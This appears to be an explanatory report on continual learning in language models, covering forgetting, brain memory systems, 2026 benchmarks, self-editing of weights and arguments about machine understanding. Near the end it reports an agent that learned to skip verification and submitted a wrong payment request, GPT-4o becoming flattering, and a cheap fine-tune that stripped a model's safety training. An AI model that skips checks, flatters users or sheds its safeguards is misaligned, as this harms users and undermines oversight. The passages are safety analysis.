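| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| After further training on B alone | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| After training on both | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Learning B made the model worse at A, because the second stage of training changed w1 to reduce the error on B without accounting for the error on A. The model has enough weights for both tasks, though. A requires w1 + w2 = 2 and B requires w1 = 0, so the weights (0, 2) solve both, and training on the two tasks together finds them.

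Alternating between the tasks also works. From (0, 1), another round on A takes the weights to (0.5, 1.5), and another on B takes them to (0, 1.5). The output on A is then 1.5, and its error halves with each further pair of rounds. This is why developers mix old material into new training data, a method called replay.

Another group of methods restricts how the weights may change. Freezing both weights at (1, 1) would protect A but make B impossible to learn. A better rule allows only changes that keep the output on A the same, which means lowering w1 and raising w2 by equal amounts. Starting from (1, 1), this leads to (0, 2). The rule requires some stored information about A. Once the two weights solve both tasks, they cannot change to learn a third without disturbing the first two. A larger network can change in more ways without disturbing what it already does.

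Researchers disagree about how badly large language models forget. Transformer describes the problem as just as inevitable in them as in the tiny networks of 35 years ago, and mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. Lampinen cites contrary findings that wider networks forget less on image tasks, partly because different tasks change their weights in more nearly independent directions, and that pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from scratch. He also points out that developers train language models in a series of very different stages, which would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

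The success of staged training is good evidence that new training does not erase everything a model learned earlier. It is weaker evidence that a model could learn safely on the job, where nobody arranges experiences as carefully as developers arrange training. Developers choose the data for each stage, can blend one stage into the next, and often penalise updates that take the model far from where it started.

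Forgetting can also look more complete than it is. Lampinen describes studies in which a network's inner layers still held much of the information about an earlier task after its performance on that task had collapsed. Most of the damage was in the output layers, and retraining those layers restored the skill fairly easily.

### Fast and slow learning in the brain

Any learner that stores its knowledge in shared connections has to balance learning new things against keeping what it already knows. The more easily its connections change, the more it learns and the more it forgets. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. Deployed language models are at the stable extreme because their weights are fixed.

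In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain handles the dilemma with two complementary learning systems, a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning neocortex. The hippocampus records each episode in a largely separate set of neurons, so a new memory does little harm to old ones. The neocortex stores knowledge in overlapping patterns, which lets it apply what it has learned about robins to sparrows but also means that rapid learning can disrupt what it already stores. If a network that has learned that birds can fly is then trained only on penguins, it may start to treat other birds as flightless. McClelland and his colleagues showed that the damage largely disappears when the training mixes occasional penguins with many other animals. The hippocampus gives the neocortex a similar mixture by replaying memories over days and weeks.

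In the two-weight example, a hippocampus would immediately store task B as a separate entry. It would then alternate between presenting A and B to the slow system until that system's weights reached (0, 2).

Machine learning researchers borrowed the idea of replay from this theory. They have generally stored exact copies of past examples, which Lampinen says came to seem impractical as tasks grew more numerous and complex. Current language models have parts roughly similar to both halves of the brain's arrangement. Their weights hold general knowledge acquired slowly, while the context window and stored notes take in new events immediately. But in ordinary use they have no regular transfer from the notes to the weights. One candidate is context distillation, which trains a model to respond without certain notes as it previously responded with them.

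The theory does not prove that a good learner must have two separate systems. Lampinen observes that the brain's systems overlap a great deal in the timescales they cover. Episodic memory, for example, is useful within a minute as well as years later. He thinks AI may need a similar range of timescales instead of a sharp boundary between the current context and everything before it. But he also thinks notes, retrieval and distillation may be enough if combined well, and that the main obstacles may be the expense and technical difficulty of updating weights often.

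### Losing the ability to learn

A network that learns for long enough can also become worse at learning, even if it doesn't have to remember anything. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and reinforcement learning. In the notation above, s(t, t) itself falls as t grows.

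*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, describes how the researchers turned the photographs into a nearly endless series of tasks. They trained a network to tell two classes of picture apart, then continued with another pair, and so on. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reuses the test with 2,000 pairs and notes that Dohare and colleagues reset the network's final layer before each new pair. Outdated answers in that layer therefore cannot explain a decline, which must come from the earlier layers.

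With standard training methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning new pairs, until they learned no better than a network with very few layers. One contributing cause is that some units stop learning. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training makes a unit's total input negative for every example, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so the training program stops adjusting them. The network loses a few more units this way with each task. Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a small share of little-used units to random values.

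Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, believes the ideas behind this method can also deal with forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience.

It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. The networks in the photograph test had only a handful of layers, and the tasks changed abruptly. Lampinen reports that two common techniques, normalisation layers and weight decay (which keeps weights from growing large), greatly reduce the problem, and language models often use both. Some researchers also think the abrupt changes cause the problem and that gradual ones would do less harm. The experiments do show that engineers cannot assume a network will keep learning just because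 training continues. Updating a language model's weights every day for ten years would test this for much longer than any developer's series of training stages.

### Learning on the job

Lampinen thinks that scale, pre-training and ordinary precautions have made forgetting and loss of plasticity much less serious for large models. He considers cumulative learning the harder problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better because of it. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they do not reliably learn an entirely new field as efficiently as one might expect after so much training. They can often pick up a new task within a context window, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later work.

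Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion from practical experience. In a 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he describes spending more than a hundred hours on tools that would use language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These short, text-only tasks should suit the models, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. Patel concludes that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements. A model that cannot do this may handle many parts of a job but still not be able to replace the person who does it. He estimates that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

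Patel uses saxophone lessons to illustrate the problem. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. If a teacher instead sent each student away after the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next student, who had to play a difficult piece after reading them, the instructions would get longer and better, but no student would ever learn to play. Patel thinks users who keep rewriting a prompt are in the teacher's position.

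Patel gave a more realistic case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that she had recently had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks that are just as specific to her laboratory. Human workers are valuable partly because nobody has to build a training program for each such task.

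The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, mostly objects that Patel gave up too early. He argues that someone teaching a language model can write hundreds of thousands of words of instructions, provide tools, and restart the model from the same state as often as necessary. He also points out that human employees need a lot of expensive training, and that some are not profitable for years.

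The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that learning on the job could work much like reinforcement learning. A worker notices that something went well or badly and adjusts, and a model could do the same. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but that these are differences of degree and are already shrinking.

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, questions the goal of humanlike learning, comparing it to insisting that aircraft engineers build a bird. He expects systems made of models, memory and tools to learn continually, though not in the way people do, and thinks developers will achieve this by improving what they already have. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another forum post, similarly claims that context and memory can replace weight updates for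 most practical purposes.

Patel's experience with essays supports these replies more than he acknowledges. After he rewrote about four paragraphs, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. Four paragraphs were therefore enough to teach it something about his taste. He could have saved those paragraphs with other examples and loaded them all at the start of the next session, as Mowshowitz suggests.

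Other cases are harder to fix with notes. Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the automatic session summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the program as a comment, which works when somebody knows in advance which reason will matter. But skilled workers often cannot put what they have learned into words, so they cannot write it in a note. Recordings and worked examples can convey some of this knowledge, but they take up much more of the context window.

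The context window is also limited. If a worker reads, says and thinks a total of about 30,000 tokens a day, a window of 2 million tokens holds about 67 working days. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes longer windows as a possible route to continual learning and estimates their growth at 30 times a year. The largest windows have not kept growing at that rate. In early 2026, *Transformer* described several models with windows of 1 to 2 million tokens, no more than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered in 2024. Retrieval can select from a much larger store, but only if the system searches for the right information.

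There may also be limits to what a model can learn from context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, while changes to the weights could create new ones. This is plausible for a skill far from anything in the training data, but the post presents it as likely rather than proven. The limit would also matter less for a model whose training already covers most office work.

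The disagreement had narrowed a little by June 2026, when Lambert and Patel discussed it again on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. Lambert said the obsession with continual learning leads the field to work on its weaknesses when it should be building on its strengths. Patel agreed that it made sense for companies to keep scaling methods that work, but he still thought comparing models with people shows what researchers must solve to reach AGI.

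### What amnesia shows

These arguments are about jobs, but a stronger claim is that cognition itself requires continual learning, so a system with fixed weights cannot really think. People with anterograde amnesia provide a natural test of this claim, because they can form few or no lasting memories of new events but keep most of their older ones.

The best-known case is Henry Molaison, an American whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The seizures became less severe, but Molaison could no longer remember what had happened a short time before. He could follow a conversation but forgot it once his attention moved elsewhere. Yet he scored 112 on an intelligence test after the operation, compared with 104 before. He still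 spoke and understood English, and he could hold a short string of digits in mind as long as nothing distracted him.

Molaison's case is strong evidence that a person can converse and reason without forming a lasting memory of what is said. Thinking depends heavily on past learning, in people as in language models, but much of it does not require forming lasting new memories.

Molaison could still learn some things. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes with practice over three days, although he did not remember having done the task before. He could also draw the floor plan of a house he had moved to after the operation and lived in for years. In his case, one learning system failed while others continued to work. No known patient thinks normally with synapses that never change, so amnesia cannot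 show that a completely fixed brain could think.

This matters for Hoel's claim that consciousness requires continual learning, which could be true even though people with amnesia are plainly conscious. Hoel suggests that every experience may have to leave some trace in the brain, and a trace could exist without becoming a memory that the person can recall later. Molaison's brain could still form such traces. Hoel also thinks that language models may have difficulty with novelty because they lack consciousness, but amnesia doesn't support this further step.

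Several writers compare language models with such patients. Transformer mentions the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he cannot form new memories. The comparison fits facts and events, but for skills the two cases are almost opposite. Molaison got better at tracing the star without remembering that he had practised, whereas a language model with stored notes has a complete record of its practice but is no better at the task when the notes are outside its context window. Molaison was therefore better placed than the model to learn a skill that notes cannot convey, such as playing the saxophone.

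A model is much better placed than Molaison was to remember what happened. He lost track of what he was doing within minutes if something distracted him, while a model can work from hundreds of pages at once. It can also read a year of well-chosen notes before each task, which no patient with a diary has time to do.

Molaison's working life is more relevant to Patel's argument than his test scores are. He never lived independently again, staying with relatives and later in a nursing home. In 1968, Milner and her colleagues reported that he had spent six months at a workshop mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, but could not describe where he worked or what he did there. His above-average intelligence had not been enough for an ordinary job. However, he could not use notes as a language model can, so his difficulties do not show that a model must have the same ones.

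## How well systems learn after deployment

A language model with fixed weights can still get better at a job if it makes good use of stored notes and a long context window. In 2026, several groups measured how well this works. The most careful studies compare a system with a copy of itself that has no memory of earlier tasks, because scores can rise just because later tasks are easier, and a strong model can do well on all the tasks without learning anything.

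### Gains from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on six tasks: working in an unfamiliar codebase, querying a database, finding free radio channels, predicting sales, playing poker and forecasting disease outbreaks. Each task is a series of problems from one setting, with hidden patterns that a model can't know from its training.

In the database task, for example, a model answers 40 questions about product reviews. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system that works this out early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

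The measure of learning is

gain = (K − F) ÷ (M − F)

where K is the system's average reward when it keeps its experience, F is its average when it starts afresh on every problem, and M is the highest possible reward. A system that earns 40 points out of 100 afresh and 55 with experience has a gain of 15 ÷ 60, or 25 per cent. A system that earns 80 either way has a gain of zero, although it does better work.

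The systems store their experience in different ways. With plain in-context learning, the whole history stays in the context window. With a notepad, the model keeps rewriting a set of notes. Mem0, a memory program, extracts facts at every step and retrieves the ten most relevant for the next. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. The commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex keep one conversation and summarise it when it grows too long.

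| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Whole history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
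| Whole history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Whole history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Plain in-context learning, the simplest method, ranked first, and more elaborate, expensive methods brought no reliable benefit. ACE cost more than three times as much as plain in-context learning with the same model and gained less than half as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is true of the overall ranking but not of every model. Mem0 did as well as plain in-context learning with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though that difference is within the margin of error.

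Notes probably work poorly partly because they leave out something that matters later, as Patel found with Claude Code's summaries. Stored lessons can also be wrong. The memory systems often generalised from a coincidence or kept outdated information, and some models failed to correct an early mistake even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

The gains also varied widely between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history clearly learned in sales prediction, where it had improved by the third problem, and in finding radio channels. It gained almost nothing in poker, outbreak forecasting or the codebase task. No system worked out the hidden structure of the outbreak task, and spurious correlations in the data seem to have misled them. Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first problem after a change of conditions, which depends on carrying over old knowledge, from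 the gain on later problems under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained virtually nothing on the first problem after a change.

On this scale, 100 per cent is the best possible reward, which a person might not reach either, so a gain of 25 per cent doesn't mean that a system learns a quarter as well as a person. The tasks also favour simply keeping earlier work in the context window, because each has only tens of problems, which fit far more easily than years of work would.

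### Experience in context, in weights or in both

Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared both ways of learning on the same tasks. Their agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, worked through 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one code library, managing files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting queries to a financial database. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It could then learn from the attempts and their results before starting the next task.

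For learning in context, the researchers put records of earlier attempts into the context window. The best policy kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones once the window was full. For learning in the weights, they trained a small set of added weights with one of two methods. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares the attempts in a group and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. SDPO uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a successful attempt, or the feedback on a failed one, and training moves the student towards what the teacher would have written.

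| Method | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights only, SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights only, GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only, best policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Same context policy and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

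Context alone added 20.6 percentage points, while the better of the two methods that update weights added 8.2. Combining both approaches worked best, but the 2.2-point gain over context alone is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. Results with the other context policies are stronger evidence for combining them. GRPO raised the mean under all four, and under one of them it added 6.3 points and improved results on all 20 task sequences.

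Learning from context also led the agent to skip checks that each new task required. It saved time by no longer looking up things it already knew, such as how an app works, but in the database setting it also increasingly submitted a correction without first running a single query. One of the app tasks was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In the attempt that Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, the agent that learned only from context asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. The agent that had also trained with GRPO asked for the correct amount, $29.75, and read the requests back before submitting. Over 16 attempts at this task, the agent with context alone checked the final result once and succeeded 10 times, while the agent with both checked 7 times and succeeded in all 16.

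Copying records of past successes may encourage an agent to leave out steps that seemed unnecessary. Reinforcement learning can correct this because attempts that skip a needed check tend to receive less reward. Mirtaheri and colleagues think this is the likely explanation but point out that they did not test it by forcing or preventing the checks. They also used one fairly small model, so the balance may differ in larger ones.

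*Continual-ARC* (2026) reports a result that favours updating a model's weights over relying on context. Its tests give a system 200 problems, meant to resemble what one person or a small team might meet over a short period. Most of the agents that relied on context, used as their developers supply them, did not learn measurably, but a model trained with a method called DAgger did. In this method, the learner attempts the problems itself, a stronger model shows what it would have done in the same situations, and the learner trains on those corrections.

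DAgger needs a stronger teacher whose reasoning is available, and the most capable model has no such teacher. Even so, the result shows that a short stream of tasks can be enough to teach a model by updating its weights. This result may also be more consistent with the other study than it first appears. The database setting had 44 tasks, about twice as many as each of the others, and it was the only one where GRPO alone did slightly better than the best context policy. Weight updates may need more experience to work well, though one setting is weak evidence for that.

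### When facts and subjects change

A worker also has to cope when the job changes. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, under several kinds of change.

In the simplest test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, raised accuracy in finance by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. The most durable method was SDFT, a kind of supervised training that uses the model from the previous stage as a teacher to limit how far the new model drifts from it. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

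The next test used four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026. The model had to learn facts that had changed without damaging those that had not. The score, F1, measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. SDFT now did badly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. SDFT pulls the model towards what it had learned earlier, which had protected it when the subjects changed but did not help when some of that knowledge needed replacing. GEPA learned the most new facts but lost some old ones. GRPO did best at improving on changed facts without losing the others. No method did well in absolute terms, as even GEPA's best score on the changed facts was only 0.24.

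GRPO then failed in a test where the feedback was unreliable. The researchers asked the model to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days, and trained it on each year from 2015 to 2020 in turn. Many such outcomes are due to luck, so reinforcement learning often rewarded bad reasoning. GRPO's accuracy fell on both past and future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from about 50 to about 62 per cent, although few future years were left to test by the end.

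In the last test, which was closest to office work, an agent had to carry out a chain of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights completed 32.4 per cent of three-step chains without a playbook and 46.5 per cent with one. Qwen3-8B could not complete any chain longer than one step until the researchers trained it on a stronger agent's successes. It then completed 40 per cent of three-step chains and 6.7 per cent of ten-step ones.

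Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough in most situations, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues found that context helped most. These findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept the agent in one unchanging setting and gave it full records of its attempts. Harrington and colleagues changed the subject or the facts, and their prompting methods reduced experience to general instructions. Context seems to work best for a stable job with a moderate amount to remember. For a job that keeps changing, no method has yet worked in every case, whether or not it changes the model's weights.

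### Networks that change as they read

The methods in these studies that update a model's weights alternate between doing a task and training on it. Google researchers have designed networks in which some of the weights change while the model reads.

Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni published the design called Titans around the start of 2025. Attention handles recent text, and a small additional network serves as a longer-term memory. For each token, the system does the following:

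1. It computes a key k and a value v from the token, as attention does.
2. The memory network receives k and predicts v. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual value.
3. The system changes the memory's weights in the direction that reduces the loss. A surprising token produces a large error and so a large change. Part of each change carries over to the following tokens, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprise.
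4. The memory's weights shrink by a small fraction, which lets old material fade and makes room for new.

To recall something, the system feeds a query into the memory and reads off the output, without changing any weights.

Suppose the memory has a single weight, which starts at 0, and its prediction is the weight times the key. The key is 1 and the value is 4, so the prediction is 0 and the error is 4. If each update halves the error, the weight rises to 2. When the same pair appears again, the error is 2 and the weight rises to 3. If the weight then shrinks by a tenth, it falls to 2.7. Repeated shrinking gradually erases a fact that never comes up again.

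The weights in the rest of the network stay fixed after training, including those that control how fast the memory learns and forgets. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni tested models with 170 to 760 million weights and reported that the memory could find facts in texts of more than 2 million tokens.

Nested Learning, which Behrouz and Mirrokni published with two colleagues later in 2025, extends the idea from one memory to several. Their model, Hope, has a series of blocks that update their weights at different rates, for example every 16, 500 and 10,000 tokens. The fastest block can hold the details of the current page while the slowest picks up what stays true from page to page. Lampinen thinks AI may need a similar range of timescales. The language models that the group trained from scratch had up to 1.3 billion weights and did better than ordinary transformers of the same size. The largest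 was less than a sixth the size of the model that Mirtaheri and colleagues used, and far smaller than the leading commercial models, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold at larger sizes.

Neither design meets Bing Liu's standard for human-level learning, which requires a system to find its own problems and training data. The memory in Titans stores whatever text arrives, by a rule its designers chose. A system with this memory could store everything an office writes in a month without detecting that it keeps making the same mistake in the accounts.

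A system can also change its weights during use without keeping the changes. Harrington and colleagues tested In-place TTT, a method that updates some weights for each input and resets them before the next, so it starts every job without experience. It forgot little but also learned little from one stage to the next.

### Models that edit weights directly

In November 2026, two groups tried a more unusual approach, in which a language model chooses new values for the weights by reasoning about them. In SEAL, a method from 2025, a model writes its own training material, but ordinary training changes the weights.

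The experiment in which a 27-billion-weight model raised its own accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent belongs to this line of work. The primary paper, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, also explains what the model changed. In one session, its answers ran past a limit of 4,096 tokens 80.5 per cent of the time, but 96 per cent of the answers it finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it did not know when to stop. It compared its internal vectors for 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, found a direction u in which they differed, and weakened that direction in two matrices of one layer:

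new W = W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

If a matrix used to output the vector (10, 3) and u is the direction (1, 0), it outputs (9.5, 3) after the edit. The edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, a small gain that was barely statistically significant. The larger gain, 6.6 points, came from an even simpler edit in another session, when the model added 0.5 to a setting in many of its layers that affects how quickly the influence of earlier text fades.

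Both edits seem to have helped mainly by letting the model finish more of its answers. Before the larger edit, the model repeated one sentence 549 times on one problem until it reached the limit. Breaking such loops is useful, but it is more like an adjustment than learning a job, because the model did not acquire new mathematics or remember anything about a user.

Fan and colleagues also gave the model a damaged copy of itself, with eight rows of one matrix overwritten with noise. The copy could not solve any problems. The model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also changed 19 healthy matrices. Together, these changes raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have raised it to 55.0 per cent.

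The other group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model. According to a Rio Times article produced by an automated newsroom, Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The gain again came from stopping the model from repeating itself endlessly. Astra could not improve another small model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. As of late November, there was no known replication of the work by Fan and colleagues. Both results make it more plausible that models can help to maintain their own weights, but neither shows continual learning.

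### The forecasts and what companies have deployed

Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic were optimistic about continual learning, and Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. But Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that models lacked continual learning and that fixing this and their other defects would take about a decade. A month later, Ilya Sutskever said on the same podcast that a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

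As of late November 2026, none of the leading developers appears to have released a general assistant whose weights change as it learns each user's work. Fan and colleagues still describe language models as normally being trained, frozen and then deployed. Some research projects have built systems that update a deployed agent's weights, including two from 2026 that Mirtaheri and colleagues cite.

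Some companies retrain their models very often. In September 2025, the developers of Cursor, a code editor, said they trained its autocomplete model on users' reactions to its suggestions and released new versions throughout the day. All users received the same weights, so the model learned what programmers in general accept rather than any one company's practices.

Douglas's forecast has therefore not yet come true, unless a good enough system of notes and context counts as a solution. The 2026 studies give some support to that generous reading, since experience in context nearly doubled a small model's success. But the best system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, which few people would call satisfying. Karpathy's and Sutskever's forecasts cover many years and can't be judged yet.

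### Why developers may keep weights fixed

The lack of products whose model weights change after deployment is weak evidence that continual learning is hard, because companies have good reasons to keep weights fixed even if they know how to update them.

One reason is the cost of serving many users. A company that kept separate weights for each user would lose most of the savings from batching, which means processing many users' requests together. Giving each user a small set of added weights reduces the problem. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a set of the size Mirtaheri and colleagues used (rank 32) has about 262,000 weights, or 1.6 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million. At that rate, a 32-gigabyte model needs about half a gigabyte more for each user. Storing this is cheap, but the company has to load it into fast memory whenever the user returns.

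Learning also takes computation. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, 16 in that study, whereas a user wants the task done only once. It also needs a reliable score for each attempt. A program can score code by running tests, but letters to clients aren't graded automatically.

Users can also teach a model the wrong things, even without malice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company thought one contributing factor was that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. If a model learned from such reactions every day and no one reviewed the result, it could drift the same way unnoticed. If several customers shared the same weights, confidential information could also leak from one to another. Removing one lesson from a network's weights is much harder than reading and deleting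 a stored note.

Safety tests are another reason, because changing a model's weights can alter behaviour unrelated to the lesson, as SDFT's damage to unchanged facts shows. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that even harmless examples weakened it somewhat. If a million users each had a model that changed daily, there would be a million new models to test every day. Automated tests could cover part of this, but specialists could not examine each model by hand. Fan and colleagues want a safety evaluation and a person's approval for every new version a model makes of itself, although their experiments measured only accuracy and whether answers finished.

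Fixed weights don't remove this problem entirely. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, only the context had changed for the agents that stopped checking their work. A safety test of a model with an empty context may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves after accumulating a year of notes.

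## Whether language models understand

The agent that asked its user's roommates for the wrong share of the electricity bill had plenty of earlier successes in its context window. A critic might say that it lacked something no memory system can supply, which is an understanding of what it was doing. Whether that is true depends on what "understanding" means, and people use the word in at least three senses:

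1. Grounding: the system's words are connected to the things they are about.
2. A working model: the system represents a subject internally in a way that supports correct inferences about it.
3. Conscious grasp: the system has the experience of understanding.

In the sentence "the kettle is boiling", grounding connects the word "kettle" to actual kettles. A working model lets someone infer that the water is hot and that the kettle will eventually run dry. Conscious grasp is awareness of what the sentence means. A system can have one of these without the others. A thermometer is connected to temperature but can't infer anything from it. A student who knows about black holes only from books can still infer a good deal about them.

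There is no agreed test for conscious grasp in a system so unlike a person. A language model trained on human writing can describe experiences whether or not it has any, and its answers would be equally useful either way. Most of the arguments and all of the experiments below concern grounding or working models.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument against machine understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself alone with a rule book in English and a supply of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes, follows the rules and hands back other shapes, and the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He has done what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he has no idea what the conversation was about. Searle later set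 out the argument in steps:

1. A program manipulates symbols according to their form alone.
2. A mind has contents, because its thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce contents.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The story of the room supports premise 3. The argument's stated subject is grounding, or how symbols could be about anything, but much of its force comes from conscious grasp. Searle knows he doesn't understand Chinese because he notices that the characters mean nothing to him. The argument doesn't count against a working model, because Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect.

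According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system can understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that what he can report in English is no evidence about whether the one that handles Chinese understands it.

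The systems reply shows that the whole system might understand even if Searle doesn't, but not that it does. It also gives reason to doubt intuitions about a man with a rule book, because nobody has reliable intuitions about a process that would take him so long. If Searle worked through a model with 32 billion weights at one multiplication per second, he would need about a thousand years for each token and more than 10,000 years for a ten-word reply.

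Searle thought that connecting the program to a camera and a robot body would not give it understanding, because the camera signals would only give the man in the room more symbols. His argument therefore applies to every computer program, however it learns and whatever it is attached to. If the argument is sound, no improvement to language models could make them understand, and no test of their performance could detect that they don't.

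### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, made a narrower argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). It concerns what a system can learn from text:

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an expression and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. No learner can work out a relation when it has access to only one side.
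4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, although it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can do with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

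The argument's premises are about grounding, but the bear example tests whether the octopus has a working model of the world. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request, its continuations were useless. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the story no longer predicts well how language models behave. This doesn't show that their words are grounded, because a chatbot has read a great deal of advice about bears, while the octopus had only the islanders' messages to learn from.

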